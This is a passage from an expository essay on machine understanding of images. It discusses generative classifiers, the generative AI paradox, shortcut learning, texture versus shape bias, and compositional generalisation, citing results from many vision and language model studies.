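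They also take the results as support for Leonardo's rule, but this is harder to accept because the highest-scoring of the first 99 trees broke the rule, with ν at 1.1, and the 625 later trees all had ν fixed at 1. The scores are also a questionable measure of how closely a tree resembles a real one. When the researchers varied only the angle, the average score fell from 0.98 at 65 degrees to 0.43 at 45 degrees, although many real trees have forks as narrow as this. GoogLeNet's first choice for two trees with right-angled forks was "broccoli", although both were in the range that the researchers themselves had found most realistic. The researchers used the same networks to choose the final parameters and to score the result, so the 99 per cent figure mainly shows that the search worked.

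The blog post *Generative Generators* (2023) describes a similar experiment with a simpler tree program, whose 36 parameters controlled things like colour, branch length and the chance of forking. Each round made several random changes to the current parameters, drew the results and kept the settings that scored best on CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a caption. After 150 rounds of 20 images each, the caption "oak tree" produced brown bark and green leaves. The caption "palm tree" produced a straight, narrow trunk, but in the colours of a beach. The blogger suggests that most photographs of palms are probably taken on beaches, so CLIP's score also depends on things that tend to surround palms. The crude drawings were also very unlike the photographs CLIP had learned from, which probably made its scores less reliable. This was a hobby project without measurements,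 and the blogger lost interest after a few days.

Bayes' rule explains both the palm and the narrow forks. The probability of a picture among palms is proportional to p(palm|x) · p(x), and the search raises only something like the first factor. It therefore favors the picture that most strongly suggests a palm, which may look like very few actual palms. Pictures of a tree half hidden behind a house are common, but a search for the highest score would never produce one.

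In both experiments, people had also written the branching procedure beforehand. Choosing one of Ruta and colleagues' 125 combinations takes at most 7 bits, so the networks contributed very little to the generator compared with the program. The classifiers contained some usable information about the shape of trees, but neither experiment extracted a generator, in Ruffini's sense, from a classifier.

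### Classifiers made from generative models

Bayes' rule makes the opposite conversion much easier, and recent image generators are good enough to try it. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a photograph x, their program adds random noise ε to it and runs the network once for each possible label y. Each time, the network has to predict the noise, given the noisy photograph and the label. The program repeats this with about 100 different samples of noise and chooses the label with the smallest average error:

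```
error(y)  =  average of ‖ predicted noise (noisy x, y) − ε ‖²
```

A small error indicates a high p(x|y). In compression terms, the program picks the label under which encoding the photograph would take the fewest bits.

The researchers wanted to know whether such classifiers depend less on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but are not part of what makes it right. They used five standard benchmarks, three of which contain groups of examples for which a common cue is misleading. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, but the training data contain very few blond men, so a network can do well by treating men as not blond. The other two benchmarks test on data from a different source or time. In Camelyon17, the training slides of tissue come from three hospitals and the test slides from a fourth. In FMoW, the test satellite images come from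 a different period than the training images, and the score is the accuracy in the region with the worst results. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on data like the training data and then on these hard cases. The researchers trained all the models from scratch.

| Benchmark | Similar data: standard classifier | Similar data: generative | Hard cases: standard classifier | Hard cases: best discriminative method | Hard cases: generative |
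|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did best on all five sets of hard cases, and on Waterbirds the difference is enormous. On CelebA they beat the best discriminative method by only half a point. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, they lost almost 11 points on ordinary data. (For text, Li and colleagues used a small language model that reads the label first and then predicts the comment word by word.)

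Their explanation is that a discriminative network can stop learning too early. Once a shortcut gives the right answer for most training examples, the remaining error is small and training hardly changes the weights. A generative model has to account for the whole image, so it keeps learning about the bird as well as the water behind it. Measurements on CivilComments fit this explanation. The training signal from typical comments soon fell almost to zero in the discriminative model but stayed roughly constant in the generative one. The diffusion models had 395 million weights and the smallest image classifiers had 26 million, but size is an unlikely explanation because larger classifiers did no better on Waterbirds.

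This is the best evidence that generative models have an advantage, but another experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the advantage doesn't come from the ability to generate. They trained three versions of the same language model on CivilComments. The first learned only to predict the label from the comment. The second also learned to generate comments, with the label placed at the end, so it learned both p(x) and p(y|x). The third learned to generate comments with the label placed first, so it learned p(x|y). On the worst group, they scored 35.7, 35.4 and 61.4 per cent. Learning to write comments made almost no difference by itself. The improvement came from learning how comments with different labels differ and using Bayes' rule to choose between the labels.

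The quality of what a model generates matters even less. On CelebA, a diffusion model reached 90 per cent accuracy at a stage when its pictures of faces still had obvious flaws. Li and colleagues explain why with a small construction. Take a good generative classifier and mix its probabilities with those of any other source of images q, which ignores the label:

```
p̃(x|y)  =  λ · p(x|y) + (1 − λ) · q(x)
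```

The term with q is the same for every label, so if the labels are equally common, the most probable label for each picture stays the same. If q produces television static and λ is 0.001, the new model draws static 999 times out of 1,000 but distinguishes oaks from ashes exactly as well as the original. Conversely, a generator that ignores its label could draw realistic trees, but p(x|oak) would equal p(x|ash) for every picture, so Bayes' rule would return only how common each species is.

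Neither generative nor discriminative classifiers are better for all data. Li and colleagues compared simple versions of both on artificial data with one reliable feature, one shortcut that was right 90 per cent of the time, and about a thousand noise features. The generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 examples, while the discriminative one needed thousands. But when they made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse on both ordinary and hard cases. They conclude that generative classifiers give more weight to features that agree with the label consistently, which is useful only if the features that matter agree with it consistently.

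A diffusion classifier also needs more computation than an ordinary classifier, which runs its network once per photograph. With 1,000 species and 100 noise samples for each, a diffusion classifier would run its network 100,000 times, unless it dropped unlikely species early. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) found that success also depends on the task. In its tests, diffusion classifiers could handle the relative positions of objects but not their number, and a model's ability to draw something did not always match its ability to recognise it.

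### The generative AI paradox

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." This makes creating a requirement for understanding. To rank the estimator higher because it comes with a generator, we need the converse, that whatever can create something also understands it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) presents evidence against the converse. Its hypothesis compares models with people. If a person and a model are equally good at generating answers to a task t, the person should be clearly better at understanding them:

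```
g(human, t) = g(model, t)   ⟹   u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε
```

Here g and u are scores for generation and understanding, and ε is a margin. The researchers tested understanding by asking models to pick the right answer from several candidates and to answer questions about text or images that a model had generated.

In the language experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced answers and chose between them. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at producing answers but worse at choosing them, and on 7 this was true of both. The most striking result was on a task where GPT-4 had to pick the correct summary of a news article. It was right every time when the wrong summaries were about something else, but only 19 per cent of the time when they contained subtle errors. People remained accurate in both cases.

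That drop probably overstates the problem, because GPT-4 may have been choosing its own style. People had written the correct summaries, while GPT-4 had written the subtly wrong ones from articles in which the researchers had swapped up to two names or other details. Human judges in the same study also often preferred GPT-4's answers to those written by people, partly because GPT-4's were longer and more elegant.

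Some of the questions have debatable answers too. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" before one of them, Bob, draws their dream house. When asked how many times Bob sketched the house, it replied that the story mentions one sketch. The researchers count this answer as an error, but it is a reasonable reading of the story.

The image experiments are weak evidence of whether a single system understands what it draws, because different systems did the drawing and the judging. Midjourney made the pictures. CLIP and a similar network chose which of two pictures matched a description, and other models answered questions about the pictures. People answered 96 to 98 per cent of these questions correctly, while BLIP-2, one of the better models, got 85 to 91 per cent. These results show that the best image generators of 2023 were more impressive than the best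 image readers, but nobody had claimed that Midjourney's abilities would carry over to CLIP.

The paradox also reversed when the instructions were strict. The researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that met conditions such as having ten words, with particular words in the third, seventh and tenth places, and it was often better at judging whether its sentences met the conditions than at writing ones that did. Which ability is stronger thus depends on the task. A model can write a good story about building a house without keeping track of every detail, because many different stories are acceptable, but very few sentences satisfy the conditions on word order.

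Later studies use unified models, which take in and produce both text and images, so one model can do both halves of the test. For *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 questions that a model can answer in text or with an image. In one, the model has to name the author of a novel or draw a portrait of that author. In another, it is shown three ducks and two other birds and has to swap the numbers, in words or in a picture. GPT-5-mini marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human markers on 92 per cent of a sample of 200.

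Most of the models answered better in words than in pictures. On general knowledge questions, Bagel, an open model, was right 88.2 per cent of the time in text and 58.5 per cent in images, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 94.6 and 62.6. Among the exceptions, Bagel scored 75.7 per cent with images and 59.2 with text when the task was to edit a picture or describe the edited result. The models had difficulty with numbers in either form, and no unified model got more than 25 per cent of the swapping questions right.

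In general knowledge, these models can describe things that they can't draw, as most people can. This counts against any general rule that such models generate better than they understand. It doesn't refute the 2023 hypothesis, which was about how models compare with people who generate equally well, because Wang and colleagues tested no people.

Part of the gap may come from knowledge that a model has but doesn't use when it draws. *GIR-Bench* (2025) reports that this happens often. In one example, a model drew the "Charging Bull" sculpture correctly when the prompt named it. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) used artificial data to separate missing knowledge and faulty reasoning from a failure to pass an answer to the part of the model that draws. It also found a large gap, and describes how a model can solve the problem in text, then use the result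 to guide the drawing.

Wang and colleagues tested the connection more directly by teaching models false facts in only one direction. For example, they trained a model to call a microwave oven a rice cooker, then checked what it drew. Training on text answers greatly improved text scores but hardly changed the pictures, and training on pictures did the reverse. The experiment used only about 100 facts, and swapping the names of kitchen appliances is an unusual kind of learning. A little more carried over when the facts were new rather than false. Even so, a model that uses the same network to draw and to name things may learn to draw a rare species of oak without being able to name it in a photograph.

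## Invariance and reliance on accidental cues

Another candidate for P is stability. A system that understands trees should presumably give the same answer about a tree when only the light, the background or the camera's position changes. Many trained networks don't, and critics often treat this brittleness as a sign that the networks understand nothing.

### What should change and what should not

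Let T stand for a change to a picture, such as taking it again from another side. A function f is invariant under T if its output stays the same. A function e is equivariant if its output changes in a regular, matching way:

```
invariance:      f(Tx)  =  f(x)
equivariance:    e(Tx)  =  T′e(x)
```

Here T′ is a rule for changing the output. Suppose the camera stands 10 degrees to one side of the toy tree, and someone moves it another 30 degrees round the trunk. The classifier should answer "tree" both times. The estimator needs a fourth number for the camera's position, and should return

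```
before:   (25, 0.7, 10, 10)
after:    (25, 0.7, 10, 40)
```

T′ adds 30 to the last number and leaves the angle, ratio and depth alone.

Without the fourth number, the estimator would mistake a change in camera position for a change in the tree's shape. The toy tree is flat, so moving the camera 30 degrees around it from the front makes it look narrower, and its first two branches seem to lean 22 degrees instead of 25. At 90 degrees the tree looks like a vertical line, and no estimator could recover the branch angle from that, so it is only fair to require equivariance for views that still contain the information.

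Invariance is too weak a test by itself, because a model that always gives the same answer passes it. Freeborn's test of agreement between predictions has the same weakness. The output must also change with what matters. If a lamp post replaces the tree, the classifier's label has to change, and if the angle of the branches increases from 25 to 30 degrees, the estimator's first number has to rise by 5.

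Real models sometimes fail this second requirement. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests models on altered versions of familiar images, including a version of this illusion in which the two circles actually differ in size. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, averaged 17 per cent accuracy on the altered images. They presumably gave the answer that fits the familiar version, so their output stayed the same when it should have changed.

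Equivariance also has a trivial solution. A lookup table that gives every picture a random serial number satisfies the equation if T′ is defined as "replace 4,817 with 62, replace 311 with 9,050" and so on through the whole table. Equivariance is a meaningful requirement only if T′ has to be a short rule that works for every tree, such as adding 30.

### Describing a generator by its symmetries

Ruffini (2025), in *Compositional Symmetry as Compression*, proposes that one reference picture and a set of adjustments to it can completely describe a generative model of pictures. For a family of cat pictures, the adjustments might include moving the camera, bending the tail, recolouring the fur and dimming the light. The description is complete if combinations of these adjustments produce every other picture in the family. A symmetry, in this sense, is an adjustment that turns any picture in the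 family into another picture in the family.

Group theory is the mathematics of changes that we can combine and undo. Ruffini uses continuous changes, where a large adjustment consists of many tiny ones, as a turn of 30 degrees consists of thirty turns of one degree. Every picture I then comes from the reference picture I₀:

```
I = γ · I₀,    with   γ = exp(θ₁D₁ + θ₂D₂ + …)
```

Each D is a tiny adjustment of one kind, each θ is how much of it to apply, and exp builds the full adjustment γ from the tiny ones. The θs are generator parameters. The full theory uses pseudogroups, whose adjustments only have to work within a limited range. For an animated cat, Ruffini arranges the adjustments in levels, from the camera and body through the limbs and face to the fur and lighting.

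This scheme suits the toy tree's angle and ratio, which can vary smoothly, but not its depth, which is a whole number of rewrites.

Ruffini argued in the earlier note that classifiers and generators are equivalent, and also showed there that a classifier's invariances determine everything about it except the names of its labels. If we have two pictures of trees and two of lamp posts, the labels stay correct when we swap the trees, the lamp posts, both or neither. We can work out from these four rearrangements which pictures belong together, though not which pair shows trees. But the list has to include every swap within a class, even a fir for a willow, so for a large collection it is no shorter than a table of labels. The later proposal gets a short description by allowing only adjustments with a few continuous parameters.

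Ruffini, Castaldo and Vohryzek conclude in *Structured Dynamics in The Algorithmic Agent* that a system whose output keeps matching a changing input must mirror the symmetries of the model that generates the data. When a cat in the input turns, the system's internal state has to change in a corresponding way, and while the cat keeps still, certain quantities inside the system should stay constant. A classifier that only has to answer "cat" or "not cat" can discard the cat's pose. So if the theory is right, a system that has to redraw its input must keep some structure that a classifier may lose.

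Ruffini leaves experiments with real networks to future work and accepts that the approach may fail when the space of possible configurations is very complex. One objection to using the prediction as a test of understanding is that a television camera wired to a screen has no model of the scene, yet it tracks its input almost perfectly, and the image on the screen turns whenever the scene does.

### How a network learns a shortcut

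Suppose the training data are 10,000 photographs, half of them of trees. Blue sky fills the top of 95 per cent of the tree photographs and 5 per cent of the others, so the rule "sky means tree" is right 95 per cent of the time. Training rewards any change to the weights that reduces the error. A network can detect blue at the top of a picture with very little processing, while detecting a branching pattern takes much more, so it will probably learn about the sky first. After that, only the 500 exceptions still push the weights towards branches. (Li and colleagues measured a similar fading of the training signal in their comparison of generative and discriminative classifiers.)

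Test photographs from the same collection have the same skies, so the network scores about 95 per cent and seems to recognise trees. But when it is given pictures of street trees in front of buildings, with no sky visible, it labels every one of them "not a tree".

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of reliance on accidental cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites examples from earlier research, including a network that calls a land bird a waterbird because there is water behind it, and pneumonia detectors that may rely on metal tokens in the image.

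Yang and colleagues tested whether large vision-language models, which aren't trained to predict a single label, have the same weakness. They started with questions about photographs that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out the errors that could be explained by a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. For each error, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 percentage points.

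On the original photographs, 15 models scored between 15 and 38 per cent, below the 41 per cent expected from guessing, partly because the photographs were chosen for GPT-4o's mistakes. The generated images give a fairer measure for o3 and o4-mini, which were not used to choose the cases. On the images with a misleading cue, they scored 50 and 51 per cent respectively, compared with 85 and 82 per cent on ordinary questions. Newer models may do better, but by 2025 training on very large and varied data had not removed the problem.

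### Texture against shape

The most famous suspected shortcut is texture. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and several co-authors reported an experiment with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the skin of an elephant. They counted how often a network named the shape and how often it named the texture:

```
shape bias  =  n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)
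```

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports that adults score about 0.96 on this measure, while standard networks usually score between 0.2 and 0.4. This suggests that a network might recognise an oak by its bark and make little use of its branches.

Later researchers found serious problems with the test. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network which names 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one which names 80 and 20 per cent. Many of the images are also hard to recognise. When standard convolutional networks, the type in the original experiment, could choose from all their labels, they named the shape in 4 per cent of cases and the texture in 21 per cent. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards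 texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that the texture covered the background as well as the object, which favoured texture in the networks' answers. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of tiles and shuffling them, or reduced texture by smoothing away fine detail while keeping the edges. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each model kept.

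| | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

With basic training, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, lost far more accuracy from the small tiles than from the smoothing, so it seems to depend mainly on local shapes, such as a single fork, rather than on texture. CLIP, which learned from images with captions, came very close to human results. The study is limited because a ResNet-50 had already classified most of the pictures with high confidence, and because smoothing leaves some texture behind.

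The same method gave different results for satellite images, where networks relied much more on texture, and for medical images, where they relied much more on colour. These cues needn't be shortcuts. A ploughed field, for example, has a characteristic texture but no characteristic outline. Bark is likewise a good cue for a tree's species, though a bad one for its branching angle.

Recent results still depend on the test. Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate pictures for shape and texture. A ResNet-50's texture bias fell from 0.77 on the old test to 0.49 on theirs, which is effectively no bias, and the larger OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models relied more on shape. Networks that were sensitive to both cues tended to be more accurate. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used another set of conflicting images and found that standard networks still relied more on texture,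 though training with language reduced this bias. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models rely more on shape than traditional convolutional networks do.

A cleverer test requires the answer to change when only the arrangement of an image's parts changes. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches. In one pair, the patches form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model scores only if it names both pictures correctly, so one that always gives the same answer scores zero, and guessing among the nine categories succeeds on average once in 81 attempts. The best of 86 models came close to human performance. Of two vision transformers with almost equal accuracy on ordinary photographs, the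 one trained with labels scored 24 per cent and the one trained on images paired with text scored 78 per cent. Training on pictures with altered textures greatly increased shape bias on the old test but made little or no difference to scores on this one.

Lu and colleagues found a similar mismatch. They trained networks on pictures that started out blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless, then improved at roughly the pace of human vision from birth to age 25. With the strongest settings, shape bias rose to between 0.90 and 0.94, close to the human figure. They also tested networks on scenes whose parts together form a hidden shape. Their best network found the shape in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 15 per cent for GPT-4o, although the researchers had told both of those models to look for it. A network trained on restyled pictures found the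 shape in only 14 per cent of cases, despite its high shape bias. High shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network recognises whole shapes.

### Whether a parameter estimator is safer

An estimator has some protection against shortcuts because a program makes its training pictures. If the program picks the background independently of the tree, the background can't predict the branching angle. *Pose Estimation of Specific Rigid Objects* (2021), a thesis on finding the position of objects in images, describes several such methods, including pasting rendered objects onto random photographs and varying the lighting. Redrawing the tree from the estimated parameters and comparing it with the original image can also reveal errors that are large enough to see, which a label alone doesn't allow.

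But an estimator can learn shortcuts too. With a ratio of 0.7, the lines in a toy tree of depth 10 add up to about 70 times the length of the trunk, and those in a tree of depth 11 to about 99 times. If the ratio varies little in training, a network can estimate the depth from the number of dark pixels without following the branches. Drawing the same tree with a thicker pen would then increase its depth estimate.

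*TreeSketchNet* (Manfredi, Capece and colleagues, 2022), a parameter estimator trained on computer-made sketches, shows how an estimator can also rely on classification. A program made 250 trees for each of five species and drew each tree from four sides, giving 5,000 sketches. All four sketches of a tree have the same parameters, so training rewards an answer that doesn't depend on the side. However, some parameters have the same values for every tree of a species. A network that recognises a palm can fill these in without measuring anything, which makes it a classifier for those parameters.

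Photographs pose a further problem, because they differ from renderings in many ways at once. *Importance of realism in procedurally-generated synthetic images for deep learning* (Khan, Cieslak and McQuillan, 2024) measured the effect on a simpler task, counting the visible leaves of maize plants. Networks trained only on images generated with an L-system had an average error of 0.08 leaves when tested on such images and 1.02 leaves, about 13 times as large, when tested on 100 real photographs.

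This is a clear loss of accuracy but not a collapse. Training on 26 photographs of a single real plant, with no synthetic images, gave a larger error of 1.33. Adding the synthetic images to those photographs reduced the error to 0.64, and with eight real plants it fell to 0.42. For canola, a more complicated plant, Khan and colleagues made five versions of the L-system, and predictions for real plants improved considerably as the renderings became more realistic. The networks had evidently learned something about the look of the renderings as well as the plants.

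A laser scan that records only points in space gives a network fewer accidental cues than a photograph, because it has no sky, shadows or bark colour. The version of *DeepTree* that follows laser scans produced plausible models of real trees, although Zhou and colleagues had trained it only on simulated ones. Errors in the parameters remain common with photographs of real crops. In examples from *CropCraft* (2024), which fits a procedural plant model to images, a simple network used for comparison made the leaves too small. If its training pictures vary the background enough, an estimator is less likely than a classifier to be misled by the background, but it can be just as vulnerable to other cues.

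### Brittleness as evidence

If a network, unlike a botanist, stops recognising trees when there is a wall behind them, it is natural to conclude that it had only ever recognised something that usually appeared with trees. The common reply is that people also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Burgert and colleagues' participants lost about a quarter of their accuracy when the small tiles were shuffled. Geirhos and colleagues note that researchers in education and animal psychology are familiar with similar problems, and suggest that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems.

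The reply holds for some failures but not others. Shuffling the tiles destroys much of the information needed to determine the answer, as does viewing a flat tree from the side, so a wrong answer in either case shows little about understanding. But a wall behind a tree hides none of the branches. If adding one changes the answer, the system must have been using something other than the branches, which counts against the claim that it understands trees.

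People make this second kind of mistake too. The two central circles in the original Ebbinghaus illusion look unequal to most people, although the surrounding circles have no bearing on their size. But a person can measure the two circles with a ruler and accept that they are equal even though they still look different. Being able to correct a misleading impression seems more important for understanding than never having one. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asking the models to double-check their answers raised their average accuracy only from 17 to 20 per cent. A model that could measure the circles with a program might do much better.

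A system that gives a brittle answer may still have the relevant information. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to list possible misleading features before answering, its accuracy on the generated images rose from 43 to 58 per cent. Its weights had not changed, so it must already have had some ability to use the better evidence. Further training on some of the misleading cues raised a smaller model's score on cues it had not trained on from 35 to 78 per cent, but lowered its score on ordinary questions by 14 points. Umbrellas usually do mean rain, so a model that ignores them will judge the weather worse in most photographs, but relying on them is a mistake when the sun is plainly visible.

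How much brittleness counts against a system also depends on what the system is supposed to understand. On Freeborn's account, which allows for partial understanding, Khan and colleagues' networks could understand how many leaves a rendered maize plant has while understanding much less about maize in photographs. The street trees count more heavily against the sky classifier, because it was tracking the sky even within its original collection.

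## Composition, reuse and internal structure

A network that ignores lighting and background can still fail on a tree that combines features found only separately in its training data. Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who has seen penguins only in snow and camels only in the desert can still recognise a penguin in the desert. This ability is valuable because combinations soon outnumber parts. For example, 32 kinds of animal and 10 backgrounds are only 42 parts to learn, but they form 320 pairs.

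### A test for the tree models

Suppose the training pictures contain only two kinds of toy tree, and the test pictures a third:

| Branching angle | 3 to 5 rewrites | 8 to 10 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 degrees | not used | training |
| 50 to 70 degrees | training | test |

The sparse trees have 7 to 31 segments and the dense ones have 255 to 1,023. Every angle and every depth in the test pictures also occurs in training, but never in the same combination.

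The hand-written generator passes the test. Its rule applies the angle at every fork, however many there are, so entering 60 degrees and a depth of 9 produces the right drawing. The estimator may still fail, and then the combined system fails too. All the dense trees in the estimator's training pictures had narrow angles, so it may have learned to return a narrow angle whenever a picture contains a lot of ink. Given a wide tree of depth 9, it might output 20 degrees, and the generator would then draw the wrong tree.

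This failure is fairly easy to repair with a working generator. A programmer can use it to draw the missing trees and add them to the training pictures, or run a search that starts from the estimator's bad guess and adjusts the numbers until the redrawn tree matches the picture.

An autoencoder is at a greater disadvantage, because its decoder was also trained on only the two kinds of tree. The training pictures don't force it to use the same part of its code for the angle in both kinds. One number might set the angle of sparse trees and another the angle of dense trees, with separate parts of the decoder drawing each kind. This autoencoder could redraw every training picture perfectly and still have no code for a wide, dense tree.

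### Programs built from parts

Bayesian program learning, an influential 2015 system by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum, treated a handwritten character as a small program for moving a pen. Each program combined strokes, simpler movements within strokes, and relations between strokes, such as one starting where another ends. The system learned common strokes from some alphabets. Given one example of a character from a new alphabet, it searched for the programs most likely to have produced it, and could then recognise or draw further examples. Its designers had decided beforehand that characters consist of pen strokes, much as the programmer in the tree example decided that trees fork. Recursive neural programs, a later design by Ares Fisher and Rajesh Rao, left more to training. A learned routine for the whole image calls routines for its parts, which can call routines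 for smaller parts.

Wang, Dauwels and Du (2025) apply the same idea to scenes in *Compositional Scene Understanding through Inverse Generative Modeling*. Their method searches for the inputs that make an image generator best fit a given photograph. The generator combines smaller models, each covering one piece of the scene, so the search can add pieces when a scene contains more objects than any training scene did. They report that the method handles additional objects, new shapes, and faces of one gender after training only on the other. It also works with existing text-to-image generators without further training. These results show that inverting a composed generator can handle new combinations, but they do not establish whether an ordinary encoder could do as well.

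### Whether perception has to invert a generator

*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. It defines a generative method as one that finds a picture's code by inverting a decoder, and a non-generative method as one that gets the code straight from a trained encoder. An autoencoder falls between the two. Training makes its encoder invert its decoder on familiar pictures, but nothing guarantees this for new combinations.

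Their theory assumes that each picture x comes from several groups of hidden numbers, z₁ to z_K, which they call slots. One slot might describe a penguin and another the background. If Z_k contains all the values of slot k that occur in training, the new combinations are

```
Z_new  =  (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_K)  minus  the combinations seen in training
```

A method succeeds if it also recovers the slots for these combinations, even if it lists the slots in a different order or describes each one in different units.

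Success would be impossible if a new combination could look like anything at all, so the theory restricts the true generator. The generator has to be smooth, different scenes must never produce the same picture, and the slots may interact only in limited ways:

```
x  =  f₁(z₁) + … + f_K(z_K)  +  polynomial terms that mix the slots
```

Without the mixing terms, the missing picture follows from familiar ones by adding and subtracting pixel values:

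```
penguin in desert  =  penguin in snow  +  camel in desert  −  camel in snow
```

A decoder of this form that draws the three familiar pictures correctly must therefore also draw the fourth correctly. The mixing terms allow some interaction between an animal and its background, and several of the same researchers proved in earlier work that new combinations are still determined when these terms are included.

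A designer can build this form into a decoder or penalise departures from it. In the case without mixing terms, the effect of changing one slot must not depend on the value of another, so the mixed second derivatives have to be zero:

```
∂²f / ∂z_k ∂z_l  =  0      for different slots k and l
```

The condition refers only to the decoder's own inputs, so a designer can apply it to combinations that nobody has seen.

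An encoder is much harder to constrain. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and the pictures a generator can produce form a thin, curved surface among all possible lists. The encoder has to behave correctly along this surface but can do anything elsewhere. Brady and colleagues prove that if a picture contains at least n³ numbers, where n is the number of hidden numbers, a correct encoder's first and second derivatives at any given point can take almost any values. For pictures of this size, the proof covers up to 53 hidden numbers. A condition on the encoder still holds along the surface, but nobody knows where the surface lies for combinations that have never appeared.

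To match the decoder, an encoder would need information about what the unseen pictures look like. This might come from very broad training data, or from examples that a decoder could draw. Choosing a suitable family of encoders is also difficult. In a simplified case, Brady and colleagues show that if a family can undo every generator of the required kind and is closed under addition, it can approximate any continuous function, which makes it too flexible to favour the right answer.

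The toy tree doesn't fit these assumptions well. Its first side branch extends r · sin a sideways, where a is the angle and r is the ratio. This expression mixes the two parameters, and the sine is not a polynomial. Depth isn't smooth either. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a learned decoder of this kind would pass the tree test. The theory suits animals in front of backgrounds better than parameters that jointly determine the position of every twig.

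Brady and colleagues used computer-made pictures of animals and withheld certain combinations from training. An answer counted as correct only if it named both animals and the background. On familiar combinations, all the encoders scored at least 99.8 per cent. The table gives their percentage accuracy on new combinations when trained from scratch.

| New combination | Encoders trained with labels | Encoder of an autoencoder |
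|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | under 1 | 7.9 |
| Animal and texture | 53.2 and 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Two animals | 95.9 and 98.0 | 99.9 |

The two animals never overlapped, so each looked the same whatever stood beside it. This probably explains the high scores in the last row.

The researchers then tried both of the repairs described for the tree estimator. First they shuffled the slots of familiar pictures, had the decoder draw the new combinations, and trained the encoder on the drawings. This raised accuracy on new pairs of animal and background from 7.9 to 83.4 per cent. They then searched for codes that redrew the test picture more closely, which raised accuracy further. Shuffling didn't work for textures, because an animal and its texture shared a slot, but the search still helped.

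Encoders that started from large pretrained models, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2, also did well on new combinations without inverting anything, so generation is not required, though it may reduce the data a system needs. A decoder is also not enough on its own. The search improved an autoencoder with one undivided code much less than it improved the version with slots. A more flexible decoder that kept the slots still reached 78.5 per cent after training on shuffled combinations. The division into slots seems to matter more than the exact form of the decoder.

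The search also favoured codes that the classifier labelled confidently, so it was not a pure inversion of the decoder. It was slow, taking about five seconds per picture (750 steps at 215 milliseconds per step for 32 pictures). The pictures were far simpler than ordinary photographs because the researchers needed to know every ingredient of every scene.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

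All these experiments evaluate a model by its outputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that produce the same cartoonish picture of a skull. Each network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns the colour at that point, so the picture shows the network's output at every point in the frame. Each unit inside the network can be drawn the same way, as a picture of how strongly it responds at each point.

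The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program then made the next generation by randomly changing weights in the parents' networks and occasionally adding units. The process had no fixed target. Left-right symmetry appeared early in the skull's ancestry, then something like a face, and only later the skull.

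Kumar and colleagues made the second network by keeping the layout of the first, replacing its weights with random ones, and training it to reproduce the picture with gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights. The two skulls look identical, but the networks differ greatly inside. In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers, and particular units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network contains an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final picture.

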